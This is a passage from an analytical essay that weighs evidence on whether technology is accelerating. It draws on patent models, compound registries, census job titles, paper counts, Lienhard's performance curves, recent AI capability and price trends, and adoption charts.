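N is the running total of patents, μ is the rate at which combinations succeed and z is the strength of the feedback. The equation is the same as Roodman's, with μ in place of s and z in place of B. If inventors can combine any two existing inventions, N inventions offer about N²/2 pairs. If a fixed fraction of those pairs succeeds each year, the yearly additions are proportional to N², so z = 1 and growth is hyperbolic. For any positive z, N is proportional to (t_s - t)^(-1/z), where t_s is the date at which N becomes infinite.

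Solé and colleagues fitted this to US patents from 1980 to 2010 and got the best fit with t_s at 2027. The exponent on the remaining time was about -0.87, which makes z about 1.14, close to what they expected if inventions combine in pairs.

They were rightly cautious about this date and admitted that choosing which years to fit was "far from simple". They found three patterns in the record. During the industrial revolution, the total grew exponentially. From then until the late twentieth century, yearly additions rose only in proportion to the square root of the total, so the growth rate fell. Only the last period looked hyperbolic, and it began just after the 1970s slump in patent grants, when any recovery would look steep.

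Patent data since 2010 do not support the forecast of infinity in 2027. The US office issued patent number 8,000,000 in August 2011. On the fitted curve, the total would have reached about 19 million by May 2021, but the office issued only number 11,000,000 that month, according to IPWatchdog's *Eleven Million Patents* (2021). The yearly figures are further off. On the curve, the number of patents per year should have multiplied more than fortyfold between 2012 and 2025. Grants actually rose by about 29%, from the 253,155 that the National Law Review gives for 2012 to Crouch's 325,800. New filings have not surged either. The National Law Review gives 542,815 for 2012 and Squires reported 475,233 for 2025, though the office may not have counted the two on the same basis.

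One possible explanation, already part of the model, is that inventions become less useful as they age. Few engineers today would build on a patent for a gas-lamp fitting. Solé and colleagues tried two ways of reducing the usefulness of old inventions in the model, and measured an invention's age by the number of patents that had come after it.

In one version, an invention's usefulness falls with age as age^(-γ), a slow decline that leaves even very old inventions with some use. If each new invention combines k old ones, the number added each year is proportional to N^(k(1-γ)), where N is the total so far. The total still becomes infinite at a finite date if k(1-γ) is greater than 1. For pairs, this happens only if γ is below one half.

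In the other version, usefulness falls exponentially with age. For pairs, this gives

dN/dt = (μ/γ²) · (1 - e^(-γN))²

When N is small, the right-hand side is almost exactly μN², and the curve looks hyperbolic. When N is large, e^(-γN) is close to zero and the yearly additions settle at μ/γ². Growth becomes linear because the pool of inventions still worth combining has stopped growing. The paper compares the obsolete inventions to a black hole expanding at the centre of technology. A researcher who saw only the early part of this curve could wrongly predict a date when the number of inventions would become infinite.

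This version of the model predicts a flat number of grants, as seen since 2021, but that isn't strong evidence for it, since the office's backlog could produce the same plateau. The model's measure of an invention's age, the number of later patents, is also doubtful. In an example from Solé and colleagues, an invention loses half its usefulness after about 350,000 later patents, which would take about eight years at the 1916 rate of grants and about thirteen months at the 2025 rate. Inventions seem unlikely to become obsolete that quickly now just because offices issue more patents. If inventions aged with time instead, a faster flow of patents would enlarge the pool of recent ones, and the model would lose the feature that makes its growth linear.

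### Breakthrough patents

The remaining option is to pick out the important patents. Researchers usually do this by counting how often later patents cite them, but the US patent office has recorded citations consistently only since 1947. Citation counts can also be a poor guide to importance. Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent had ten citations by March 2018, while a 2002 patent for a method of swinging on a swing, issued to a five-year-old, had eleven by June 2018, several of them from patents on proteins that bind to DNA.

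In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020) analyzed the text of more than nine million patents. They defined an important patent as one whose text differs from that of earlier patents and resembles that of later ones.

To compare two patents, they gave each word a weight that is high if the patent uses the word often and few earlier patents used it at all. Nikola Tesla's 1888 motor patent, for example, was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current", which became common later. A standard method, which counts patents from all periods, would treat the phrase as ordinary. They then scored the overlap between the two sets of weighted words from 0, for no words in common, to 1, for the same words in the same proportions. The median score was 0.078, so most pairs of patents have little distinctive wording in common.

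Kelly and colleagues measured a patent's importance by dividing its total similarity to patents filed in the ten years after it by its total similarity to patents filed in the five years before it. Elias Howe's 1846 sewing-machine patent scores high because no earlier patent resembled it closely, but sixteen patents from the next five years did, all for sewing machines. The researchers subtracted the average score for each year of issue, because language and the number of patents change over time. They called the top 10% of all patents breakthroughs and divided each year's count by the US population.

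The method does reasonably well on famous inventions. Of about 250 historically significant patents, the average one ranked above 74% of all patents by text and above 54% by citations. Removing differences between years nearly closes the gap, to 78% by text and 75% by citations. The method also makes some bad mistakes, ranking both pasteurisation and Morse code in the bottom fifth.

The index has three waves. The first came from electricity and transport, and included the telephone, electric lighting and improvements to railways. Kelly and colleagues date it to the 1880s in their summary and to 1870–1880 in their main text. The second lasted from about 1920 to 1935 and came largely from electricity and chemicals, including plastics such as PVC and nylon. The third began around 1985, with computers, genetics and telecommunications. Breakthroughs per head fell between the waves. This pattern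 looks like neither steady acceleration nor Huebner's single peak, and it differs from the long decline that other researchers have found in how "disruptive" patents are.

The first two waves are more convincing because patents per head were roughly flat from 1870 to 1930. The rise in breakthroughs in that period must therefore come from the content of the patents.

The wave since 1985 is harder to interpret. Subtracting each year's average removes any change that affects all patents equally. If the spread of scores stayed the same from year to year, a tenth of each year's patents would always count as breakthroughs, and the index would follow the number of patents per head. Patents per head rose sharply after 1980. Kelly and colleagues also warn that when firms in a field such as software start patenting more, its early patents look influential because so many similar ones follow. Computing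 and genetics surely produced major inventions in those decades. But a claim of acceleration would need the latest wave to be higher than the earlier two, and its relative height depends partly on the same legal and commercial changes that inflated the raw count.

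## What do counts of chemicals, job titles and papers show?

Changes in law, fees and company strategy push patent counts up and down, so it helps to check them against records kept for other purposes, such as chemists' records of new compounds, census officials' records of new job titles and publishers' records of papers. These records have distortions too, but mostly different ones.

### New compounds

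Compounds are a better unit than inventions, because two samples with the same molecular structure are the same compound and nobody has to judge whether it is important enough to count. In 2019 a team in Leipzig that included Eugenio Llanos and Guillermo Restrepo used Reaxys, a database of chemical reactions, to count the new substances reported in academic journals each year from 1800 to 2015. That number grew by about 4.4% a year, according to *To the Very Core of Chemistry* (2019), a summary from MPI MiS, the Max Planck institute that took part. Restrepo's *Chemical space* (2022) gives a doubling time of 16 years. The fitted curve rises from about 50 new substances in 1800 to about 565,000 in 2015.

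The team divided these two centuries into three periods, which differ in how much output varied from year to year, not in how fast it grew. Until about 1860 output varied widely, perhaps because there were so few chemists that one laboratory's bad year affected the total. Then chemists adopted structural theory, which explains a compound by the arrangement of its atoms, and could plan new compounds instead of finding them by chance. Output became much steadier and consisted mostly of carbon compounds. Around 1980 it became steadier still, as chemists made more compounds that join metals to carbon. Restrepo says the cause of this last change is unknown but suggests computers or better instruments.

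The world wars interrupted the long-run trend but did not change it. By Restrepo's figures, the First World War set yearly output back 37 years and the Second set it back 16, which on that trend are falls of about four fifths and one half. The first was worse because so much of the world's chemical research and industry was in Germany. After each war, output grew faster than 4.4% a year until it returned to the trend. MPI MiS reports the team's guess that the steady rate comes from the structure of the network of chemical reactions, but exponential growth in the number of chemists may be enough to explain it.

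When output grows at a constant rate, the newest figures look dramatic in every generation. Restrepo illustrates the pace by claiming that chemists reported as many new substances in 2015 as in all the years from 1800 to 1992, but his own equation gives an end date of about 1941. On a curve like this, output in any year matches the total reported up to about 75 years earlier, so a chemist in 1900 could have made a similar claim.

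The growth rate is constant only in the long run. Output in a typical year lies between 30% below the fitted curve and 43% above it. If growth ran one percentage point faster for thirty years, output would be about 35% above the curve, which is within that range. The record is therefore evidence against a growth rate that has climbed steadily for two centuries, but it is compatible with a modest rise in the last few decades.

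### Other counts of the same thing

Other researchers have counted compounds differently and found different rates. Joachim Schummer, a philosopher of chemistry, counted them by hand from the indexes of printed handbooks. A team led by the chemist Bartosz Grzybowski counted only organic compounds. The Chemical Abstracts Service (CAS), a division of the American Chemical Society, numbers every substance it finds in the published literature, and the milestones in its count give a third series.

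| What was counted | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New substances in journals (Llanos and colleagues) | 1800–2015 | 4.4% | 16 |
| Known substances in handbooks (Schummer) | 1800–1995 | 5.5% | 13 |
| Known organic compounds (Grzybowski's team) | 1850–1900 | 8.3% | 8 |
| Known organic compounds (Grzybowski's team) | 1900–2004 | 4.4% | 16 |
| Substances in the CAS registry | 1990–2009 | about 9% | 8 |
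| Substances in the CAS registry | 2009–2015 | about 12% | 6 |
| Substances in the CAS registry | 2015–2025 | about 8% | 9 |

Over two centuries, growth of 5.5% a year rather than 4.4% makes the final number about ten times larger. The fast start in organic chemistry is easier to explain, because the field was new in 1850. Inorganic chemists already had a large stock of compounds, which Grzybowski's team left out of their count.

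CAS's *50 millionth unique chemical substance recorded in CAS Registry* (2009) called the milestone a sign of "the accelerating pace of scientific knowledge", because the latest ten million entries had taken nine months and the first ten million had taken 33 years. Growth at a constant percentage rate would produce most of that contrast, but going from 40 to 50 million in nine months is a growth rate of about 35% a year, far above the registry's average. At that rate the registry would have reached 100 million in a little over two years, but it took about six. Sciencebase's *100 million chemicals*, a science journalist's blog post, gives a count of 219 million for March 2025.

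The registry is also a poor check on patent counts because patents were its main source of new entries by 2009, according to *CAS REGISTRY approaches 50 millionth registration*. CAS also counts alloys, mixtures and polymers, and lists 69 million protein and nucleic acid sequences in addition to 204 million other substances. Restrepo's equation, fitted to journals alone, gives about 18.5 million substances by 2022. Totals for the number of known chemicals can therefore differ more than tenfold, depending on the source.

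### What chemists do with new compounds

Most new compounds are not new technologies. Schummer (1999) reported that about three quarters of 400 general chemistry papers surveyed presented at least one new substance, and concluded that making new substances had become largely "an end in itself". Papers in the CAS index averaged about half a new substance each in 1950 and two by the late 1990s. He suspected that the databases encouraged this, since they file chemical knowledge by substance and so reward chemists who supply more substances.

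The way chemists make compounds also suggests variation more than novelty. A typical reaction combines a little-known substance with one from a small set of frequently used ones, which *Spaces of mathematical chemistry* calls "toolkit compounds". Acetic anhydride is the best-known example. Chemists rarely use a new compound to make another.

The number of chemical reactions has grown exponentially, but Restrepo reports that new classes of reaction, which are new ways of making chemicals, have grown at most linearly since 1900, and few of these classes became popular. This matches what Youn and colleagues found in patents, where many new combinations come from a slowly growing stock of methods.

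CAS disputes the idea that chemistry is becoming less inventive. It says a 2019 study by its scientists shows that structural innovation is accelerating, based on molecular frameworks, the rings and chains that form a molecule's skeleton. Restrepo draws a different lesson from the same study, that the more often chemists had already used a framework, the more likely they were to use it again. Both can be true, because chemists can add new frameworks faster while still basing most of their compounds on old ones. The study covered only 2009 to 2018, which is too short a period to establish a long-run trend.

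Few compounds are found to have a use, and those that are matter more. ChEMBL, a public database of molecules with known biological effects, gained about 70,000 molecules per release between 2009 and 2025, according to *The (r)evolution of chemical space and molecular modeling*. That is roughly 160,000 a year, while CAS registered about 12 million a year in the latter part of that period.

Even fewer chemicals are used commercially. In 2020 a team led by Zhanyun Wang at ETH Zurich combined 22 official registers from 19 countries and regions and found about 350,000 chemicals and mixtures registered for production and use, roughly one for every 600 substances in the CAS registry. Chemistry World reports that companies keep the identities of more than 50,000 of these confidential and that another 70,000 are too poorly described to identify.

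The total number of registered chemicals was about three times earlier estimates. In *Underestimated chemical diversity*, Wang attributes the increase mainly to counting more registers, including those of developing countries, so it is not good evidence of rapid growth.

A register that covers the same ground each time is a better guide to growth. The US Environmental Protection Agency lists the industrial chemicals that companies have made in or imported into the United States, apart from exempt groups such as drugs and pesticides. EPA's *Now Available* (2020) gives 86,405 chemicals, 41,484 of them in active use. EPA's *Now Available* (2025) gives 86,862 and 42,578. The full list grew by about 0.1% a year and the active part by about 0.5%, a rate at which the active part would take some 145 years to double. The active part gained 1,094 chemicals and the full list only 457, so more than half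 of the active part's increase probably came from old chemicals returning to use. These figures cover only five years in one country, and China now makes more than a third of the world's chemicals. Still, both counts grew far more slowly than a registry growing 8% a year.

### New job titles

New technologies also show up in the work people do. The US census listed Orville and Wilbur Wright as bicycle merchants in 1900 and as inventors of aeroplanes in 1910. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) used census job descriptions like these to track new kinds of work from 1940 to 2018.

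Americans describe their jobs to the census in their own words, and clerks match each answer to an index of about 30,000 titles. When clerks keep meeting a title that fits nothing in the index, their managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. Autor and colleagues compared each edition of the index with the one before, so a title that first appears in the 1950 edition dates from the 1940s. They used software to find candidates, then checked them by hand and removed titles that were only reworded, such as "Software applications developer" when "Software developer" was already in the index.

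A title enters the index when the job becomes common, which can be long after the technology appeared. "Airplane designer" entered four decades after the Wrights' answer, and "Artificial intelligence specialist" entered in 2000. As a check, Autor and colleagues searched digitised books and found that the typical new title entered the index in the decade when its use in print peaked or the decade before.

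They estimate that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles added since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% in factory production. These figures are approximate because the census doesn't publish how many people hold each title. The researchers assumed that if a quarter of the titles within an occupation were new, a quarter of its workers held them. In individual answers from 1940, the number of workers in new titles rose with the share of new titles, but by less than this assumption implies.

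If 60% of titles were also new and none of the old ones had disappeared, the number of titles would have grown to two and a half times its original size in 78 years. That is about 1.2% a year, or a doubling in nearly 60 years. The true rate is probably lower, since the 60% figure gives more weight to expanding occupations, where new titles are most common.

We can't tell from an average over eight decades whether new job titles arrived faster at the end than at the beginning. The clearest change Autor and colleagues found is in which kinds of jobs gained new titles. Before 1980, many were in factory and office jobs with middling pay. Since then, most have been in well-paid professions, with a smaller group in low-paid services, and the flow of new titles into middle-paid jobs has fallen sharply. This shift is not evidence that the pace has changed.

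Many new titles have little to do with technology. "Tattooer" entered the index in 1950, "Hypnotherapist" in 1980 and "Sommelier" in 2010, and each probably owes more to taste and income than to invention. New titles also appear more slowly in occupations that lose business to imports, and faster in those with a growing number of customers.

Only some new technology creates job titles. Autor and colleagues compared the text of patents with descriptions of jobs. New titles followed inventions that improved what an occupation produces, as solar cells did for electricians, but not inventions that replaced workers' tasks, as automatic mail sorters did. To test whether the first kind of invention caused the new titles, they used breakthrough patents from two decades earlier to predict later inventions, and the link remained. New job titles are therefore reasonable evidence that some inventions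 changed working life, but a decade of rapid automation could produce hardly any.

### Scientific papers

Papers have the longest record. Data from four large bibliographic databases, reaching back to the seventeenth century, show the cumulative number of papers growing by an average of 4.1% a year, which doubles it about every 17 years. Growth has sped up, slowed down and sped up again. The total doubled about every 24 years until the early nineteenth century, every 13 years from 1815 to the 1880s, every 19 years until 1952 and every 14 years since. The pace since 1952, about 5.1% a year, is slightly slower than the pace from 1815 to the 1880s.

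The information scientist Milojević, writing for the OECD, describes similar swings in the yearly number of papers in one database, the Web of Science, from 1900 to 2020. Growth was fastest just after the Second World War, when output doubled in nine years. A running total smooths out such a burst, which is one reason to look at both. Neither series shows a growth rate that keeps rising. The early figures may be too low because databases miss old papers that nobody has digitised, which would make long-run growth look faster than it was.

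Most of the growth in papers probably comes from growth in the number of researchers, not from each one publishing more. More papers need not mean proportionally more knowledge, because authors can split one finding across several papers or repeat an old experiment with a small change. Milojević measures the number of papers separately from the range of ideas in them. Some papers report discoveries that lead to new technologies decades later, but most papers never lead to any.

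Paper counts are becoming harder to interpret. Language models have made papers much quicker to write, whether or not there is anything new to report, and have also begun to produce real discoveries. A surge in papers in the mid-2020s could come from faster writing or from more discoveries, and the count alone will not show which.

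## Are individual technologies improving faster than they used to?

A performance curve tracks one measure of how well a technology works over time, such as the seconds a clock gains or loses in a day. Counts of patents, compounds and papers don't measure this. Performance curves would show acceleration if existing technologies started improving faster, or if newer technologies improved faster than older ones ever did.

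### Why so many performance curves are exponential

Moore's law is the best-known performance curve, but researchers have found the same shape in dozens of other technologies. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, review this work and write the pattern as

Q = Q₀·e^(k(t - t₀))

Q is performance in year t, Q₀ is performance in the starting year t₀, and k is the yearly rate of improvement, compounded continuously. Performance doubles every 0.69/k years. The rate differs greatly between technologies, but within one technology it stays roughly constant for decades.

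One likely reason is that an improvement tends to raise performance by a percentage rather than a fixed amount. A valve that cuts an engine's fuel use by 2% does so whether the engine is efficient or inefficient. Singh and colleagues also mention the theory that inventors combine existing ideas, so a larger stock of ideas produces larger improvements.

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described a different regularity. Each time the total number of units ever made doubles, the cost of a unit falls by the same percentage. In symbols,

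c = c₀·X^(-w)

where X is cumulative production as a multiple of its starting value, c₀ is the starting cost and w measures how fast makers learn.

Under Wright's law, cost falls with cumulative production, while under Moore's law it falls with time. The two laws coincide when cumulative production grows exponentially. If cumulative production is X = e^(gt), Wright's law, c = c₀·X^(-w), becomes c = c₀·e^(-wgt), which is Moore's law with a rate of wg. For example, if each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by 20%, w is about 0.32. If cumulative production then grows 20% a year, it doubles every 3.8 years and cost falls by 5.7% a year.

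Wright's law and Moore's law give different predictions when production stops growing. A factory that has made the same number of units every year for ten years needs another ten years to double its total output, then twenty, then forty. Under Wright's law, its cost per unit therefore falls more and more slowly, while under Moore's law it keeps falling at the same rate.

Successful products usually sell in growing numbers, so the two laws are hard to tell apart in ordinary data. Weapons production during the Second World War changed abruptly enough to help separate them. Singh and colleagues cite an analysis of that production in which experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to falling costs. Neither law includes research effort, which has had to grow enormously to keep Moore's law going.

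### Most technologies improve slowly

Few technologies have a long performance record, so Singh and colleagues estimated rates of improvement from patents. They sorted about 5.1 million US patents from 1976 to 2015 into 1,757 fields. Patents are classified under both an American and an international system, and a field consists of the patents that share a class in both. The American and international classes for combustion engines, for example, share 20,575 patents. The classes for image projectors and electrical switchboards share only two, fewer than the nine expected by chance, so the researchers discarded that pair.

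Technologies tend to improve faster when their patents are central in the citation network, meaning that many chains of citation between other patents run through them. In earlier work, the correlation between a similar measure of centrality and the logarithm of the improvement rate was 0.8. Singh and colleagues fitted an equation to thirty technologies whose improvement rates researchers had already measured, then applied it to every field.

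| Field | Estimated improvement per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Network management software | 228.8% | 3.6 months |
| Semiconductor devices | 42.6% | 1.6 years |
| Internal combustion engines | 14.0% | 5 years |
| Batteries and fuel cells (non-aqueous) | 13.3% | 5 years |
| Pharmaceuticals | 7.1% | 10 years |
| Enzymes for making and copying biological molecules | 5.6% | 12 years |
| Candles | 2.8% | 25 years |

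The average field improves by 19% a year, but a minority of very fast fields pulls this figure up, and more than 60% of fields improve by less than 12.5% a year. Only 201 of the 1,757 fields, about 11%, improve faster than the 36.5% a year that Singh and colleagues give for the integrated chips of Moore's law. More than half of those 201 are in computing and communications, and the twenty fastest fields all involve software. The slowest 134 fields, mostly simple mechanisms such as handles and trailer hitches, improve by less than 5% a year. The number of patents in a field explains only about 2% of the variation in improvement rates.

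These estimates are least reliable for the fastest fields, because hardly anyone has measured the performance of software over long periods. They are also sensitive to average centrality, since a difference of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 nearly doubles the estimated rate. The finding that most technologies improve slowly is more reliable, because the distribution of estimated rates resembles the one from measured cost records of about 53 technologies. But the method gives each field a single rate for the whole period, so it cannot show whether any field has sped up.

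### Lienhard's fourteen technologies

To see whether newer technologies improve faster, we need to compare performance curves that began at different dates. *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s* (Lienhard, 1979) does this for fourteen technologies.

He first limited his study to technologies that were too complex for a few inventions to perfect, and in which engineers were trying to improve the quality he measured. He left out the size of ships and the height of buildings because he doubted that anyone wanted size for its own sake. If a new design changed the character of a device, as electrical timekeeping did to the mechanical clock in the 1920s, he treated the result as a new technology. If natural limits stopped further progress, he called the technology complete and ended its record.

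Lienhard measured progress over thirty years, roughly the length of an engineer's inventive career. The time constant is the number of years a technology's quality takes to improve by a factor of e (2.718). If quality multiplies by n in thirty years, the time constant is 30/ln n, and the doubling time is 0.69 times that.

He worked out five examples himself, took four from the *Guinness Book of World Records* and took five from other engineers' articles. In order of starting date, they are:

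| Technology and measure | Record | Gain per 30 years | Time constant (years) | Lienhard's formula (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical clocks, accuracy | 1400–1920 | 1.95× | 45.1 | 40 |
| Steam power, fuel efficiency | 1742–1850 | 2.5× | 32.6 | 40 |
| Human flight, greatest height | 1792–1961 | 2.64× | 31.0 | 40 |
| Land transport, speed | 1803–1965 | 1.86× | 48.5 | 40 |
| Well drilling, depth | 1841–1962 | 2.52× | 32.5 | 31.1 |
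| Refrigeration, coldness | 1860–1936 | 21.5× | 9.8 | 18.3 |
| Diving vehicles, depth | 1865–1960 | 3.46× | 24.2 | 15.9 |
| Light bulbs, light per watt | 1880–1960 | 6.4× | 16.1 | 10.5 |
| Air transport, speed | 1884–1967 | 10.1× | 13 | 9.4 |
| Radio, broadcast frequency | 1896–1960 | 18,500× | 3.1 | 6.7 |
| Liquid-fuelled rockets, height | 1926–1957 | 807× | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| Particle accelerators, energy | 1930–1960 | 100,000× | 2.6 | 2.6 |
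| Computers, bits per addition time | 1945–1970 | 10¹²× | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Integrated circuits, components | 1959–1976 | 2×10⁹× | 1.4 | 1.2 |

Lienhard drew two conclusions. The first is that an established technology keeps its rate of improvement. Land transport got faster at the same pace from Richard Trevithick's steam car of 1803 to the jet-powered cars of the 1960s, even after aircraft overtook it. The second is that newer technologies improve faster. Those that began before the 1830s had time constants of about 40 years. For later ones the time constant T shrinks exponentially with the starting year s:

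T = 40·e^(-(s - 1832)/35.8)

The correlation for the ten later technologies is 0.92. On this account, technological change accelerates because new technologies improve faster from the start, while older ones keep improving at the same rate as before. Lienhard thought advances in technology began to drive further advances in the 1830s, as firms and engineers learned to organise invention. The curve doesn't test that explanation, and other things changed in the nineteenth century, including the number of engineers.

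### Extending the formula to AI

For a technology that began in 1979, the formula gives 40·e^(-147/35.8), or 0.66 years (about eight months). Lienhard calculated that such a technology would improve five-million-fold in a decade. For one that began in 2020, the formula gives 0.21 years, or about two and a half months. That technology would improve more than 10²⁰-fold in a decade, which hardly any physical quantity could sustain.

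The length of software task that an AI system can complete half the time, as measured by METR, now doubles about every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. That is a time constant of about 5.2 months. The price of AI is changing at a similar rate. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The price fell about 13-fold a year, a time constant of 4.7 months. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question with one OpenAI model. Less than eighteen months later, it cost 0.04 cents with another.

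AI is improving about half as fast as the formula predicts for a technology that began in 2020, but more than twice as fast as any technology in Lienhard's table.

The growth in the length of tasks AI can complete does not fit his other conclusion, that an established technology keeps improving at the same rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Some of that change depends on the choice of tasks. METR's older set gave 165 days since 2023 and 109 since 2024, but both sets show progress speeding up. It is unclear whether progress is still speeding up, because the newest figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is no shorter than either estimate since 2024, though it comes from a harder set of tasks.

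Other measures suggest that the acceleration came with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of ability. On three of them, progress became two to three times faster with reasoning models. The fourth, a set of machine-learning puzzles that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. Lienhard might have called reasoning models a new technology, in which case the acceleration would not contradict his rule.

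In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that scores on its general index of ability rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models, compared with 6 for earlier ones. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. That was above the trend of about 168 and at the upper edge of the range Epoch AI expected for the next record. One score isn't enough to show that progress has accelerated again.

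METR's doubling times are more reliable than its estimates of task length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis could not test whether METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could also bias the results.

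A steady doubling time on these tasks is also weak evidence of how fast AI is improving at work that computers can't check. In November 2026 METR added tasks that require judgment, such as designing new evaluations of AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

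The units are also a problem. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has equal steps, as a thermometer does. Epoch AI's index rises in a straight line while task length rises exponentially, though both track many of the same models. Price is the best unit for comparing AI with other technologies, since a dollar means the same thing for a battery and a chatbot. But Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, objected that investors let AI companies sell at a loss, so prices may have fallen faster than costs.

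### Problems with the sample

Lienhard's sample is tiny, with four technologies behind the claim that nothing changed before the 1830s and ten behind the claim of acceleration afterwards. For most of the ten, the observed time constant differs from the formula's by a third or more, and for refrigeration the formula gives nearly twice the observed value.

The trend doesn't depend entirely on computing. Without computers and integrated circuits, the same calculation gives a time constant that shrinks by a factor of e every 38 years instead of every 36, with a correlation of 0.86.

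The starting dates matter more. Lienhard's table dates human flight from 1792, although balloons reached 9,000 feet in 1783. He writes that little more could happen until fliers had breathing equipment, and he measures progress from 1923. With a 1923 start, his formula gives a time constant of about 3 years, but he observed 31. If we add flight, dated from 1923, to the ten later technologies, the correlation drops from 0.92 to 0.76 and the figure for 2020 rises from 2.5 months to 4.7. The new figure happens to match AI's falling price, but only because we changed one date out of fourteen. AI's starting date is also debatable. If we date it from the first neural networks of the 1950s, the formula gives more than a year, and AI has improved much faster than that.

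His rules also make it easier to conclude that an established technology improves at a steady rate, because they let him treat a sudden speed-up as the start of a new technology and a slowdown as the completion of the old one. The efficiency of steam engines multiplied by 2.5 every thirty years until about 1850 and then levelled off, so he ended the record there. Had the curve continued, steam engines would have passed 100% efficiency by about 1911, which is impossible. Land and air travel would show a dramatic acceleration in the twentieth century if treated as a single technology, but they show two steady curves when treated separately.

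Differences in the length of the records could also produce a false trend. Technologies that began later have shorter records, such as 17 years for integrated circuits compared with 121 for well drilling. If most technologies improve fastest when they are young, the newest ones will look fastest even if nothing has changed between generations. Roodman and Bye found this early speed in AI prices, with the price of a given level of ability falling 66% a quarter at first but 32% a quarter two years later. Transistor density also doubled more slowly as chips matured.

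The most serious problem is that Lienhard's sample favors successes. He took his most modern examples from articles about fast-moving fields and from a book of records, and neither is likely to include a recent technology that barely improved. Singh and colleagues estimate that one such technology, automatic vehicle washing, improves by 3.1% a year, a time constant of about 32 years. Nobody could have invented it before the car, so Lienhard's formula gives a time constant of less than nine years. Singh and colleagues' estimate for tools that make and copy biological molecules, a field that genetic engineering transformed in the 1970s, implies a time constant of about 18 years, while the formula gives less than one.

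Roodman and Bye provide a further check by comparing AI with four other technologies. Of the five, only computing was in Lienhard's sample, and the price records for lithium batteries, DNA sequencing and AI all began after his study. The dates come from a chart in Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Roodman and Bye report that AI's price fell four times faster than that of DNA sequencing, six times faster than computing's, 18 times faster than that of lithium batteries and 54 times faster than electricity's. If these are ratios of exponential rates, they can be converted into time constants.

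| Technology | Price record | Time constant (years) | Lienhard's formula (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1892–1973 | 21 | 7.5 |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Lithium batteries | 1991–2024 | 7.0 | 0.5 |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2022 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| AI | 2021–2026 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The newest technology improved fastest and the oldest slowest, which supports Lienhard's general idea. But all five improved more slowly than his formula predicts. Lithium batteries, which came half a century after electronic computing, improved about a third as fast as computing and about a fifteenth as fast as the formula predicts. Some of the records begin later than the technologies themselves, but dating lithium batteries and DNA sequencing from the 1970s would raise the formula's prediction only to about eight or nine months. Roodman and Bye chose technologies that transformed their fields,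 so the comparison probably leaves out slow ones.

The fastest technologies today improve faster than the fastest of the nineteenth century, but many others still improve at the pace of Lienhard's oldest examples. A time constant of 40 years means improvement of 2.5% a year, close to the estimates for candles and hand tools.

### Can a few fast technologies speed up everything?

Whether a few fast-improving technologies speed up change overall depends on how they combine with the slow ones. Suppose one technology improves by 35% a year and another by 5%, both compounded continuously, and neither rate changes.

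If the two technologies are substitutes and we add their outputs, the total at first grows by 20% a year. Growth rises to about 34% after ten years as the fast technology comes to dominate, even though neither technology improves any faster than before.

If a product needs both, we add their costs instead. Suppose each accounts for half the cost at the start. Total cost falls by 20% a year at first. After ten years, the fast component is almost free and the slow one accounts for about 95% of the remaining cost, so the total falls by only 6% a year, even though each component's cost is still falling at the same rate as before.

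Real products contain both kinds of combination. Cheaper computing does little to lower the price of a house while builders still need concrete, land and labour, but it can change a whole industry when software takes over a task that people or machines used to do, as it did with film photography. A few very fast technologies therefore produce general acceleration only to the extent that they replace slow ones. Most of the fields that Singh and colleagues measured improve slowly, and many, such as drugs, packaging and drainage, make things that software cannot replace. AI could have a wider effect than earlier fast technologies if it takes over designing and improving the slow ones.

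## Do new technologies spread faster than old ones did?

A technology can improve quickly and still change little if few people use it. Many writers argue that people now take up new products much sooner than they used to, usually citing a chart of the share of American homes that had each product over time. In the version in the World Economic Forum's *A brief history of technology*, the telephone, invented in 1876, reaches 80% of homes only in the 1960s, while the tablet computer goes from almost nothing to 50% in about five years. A similar chart in the *Survey of Product Impact in the Connected Economy* (2025), from the American technology industry association CCIA, runs from electricity to generative AI.

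The contrast is real, but much of it comes from how people draw the chart.

### When to start the clock

An adoption curve can start in the year of invention, the year of first sale, or the year when the product reached some minimum share of homes, such as 10%. CCIA counts electricity from 1882, when Thomas Edison's first power station began to supply part of Manhattan. Electricity then took about thirty years to reach 10% of homes, but only about ten more to reach a third.

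How long radio took to spread depends on the starting date. ITIF's *Technology Feels Like It’s Accelerating*, a second sceptical article from the Washington think tank, reports that radio went from 10% of American homes in 1925 to 68% in 1935. That second date is 39 years after 1896, the starting date in Lienhard's table, but only 15 years after the first commercial station opened in 1920. The internet reached 60% of Americans in 2002, 19 years after the network adopted its present protocols in 1983 but only seven years after it opened fully to commercial traffic in 1995. From either kind of starting date, the internet spread about twice as fast as radio. The gap is smaller over the steep part of each curve, where radio gained about 6 percentage points a year from 1925 to 1935 and the internet gained about 8 a year from 1997 to 2002.

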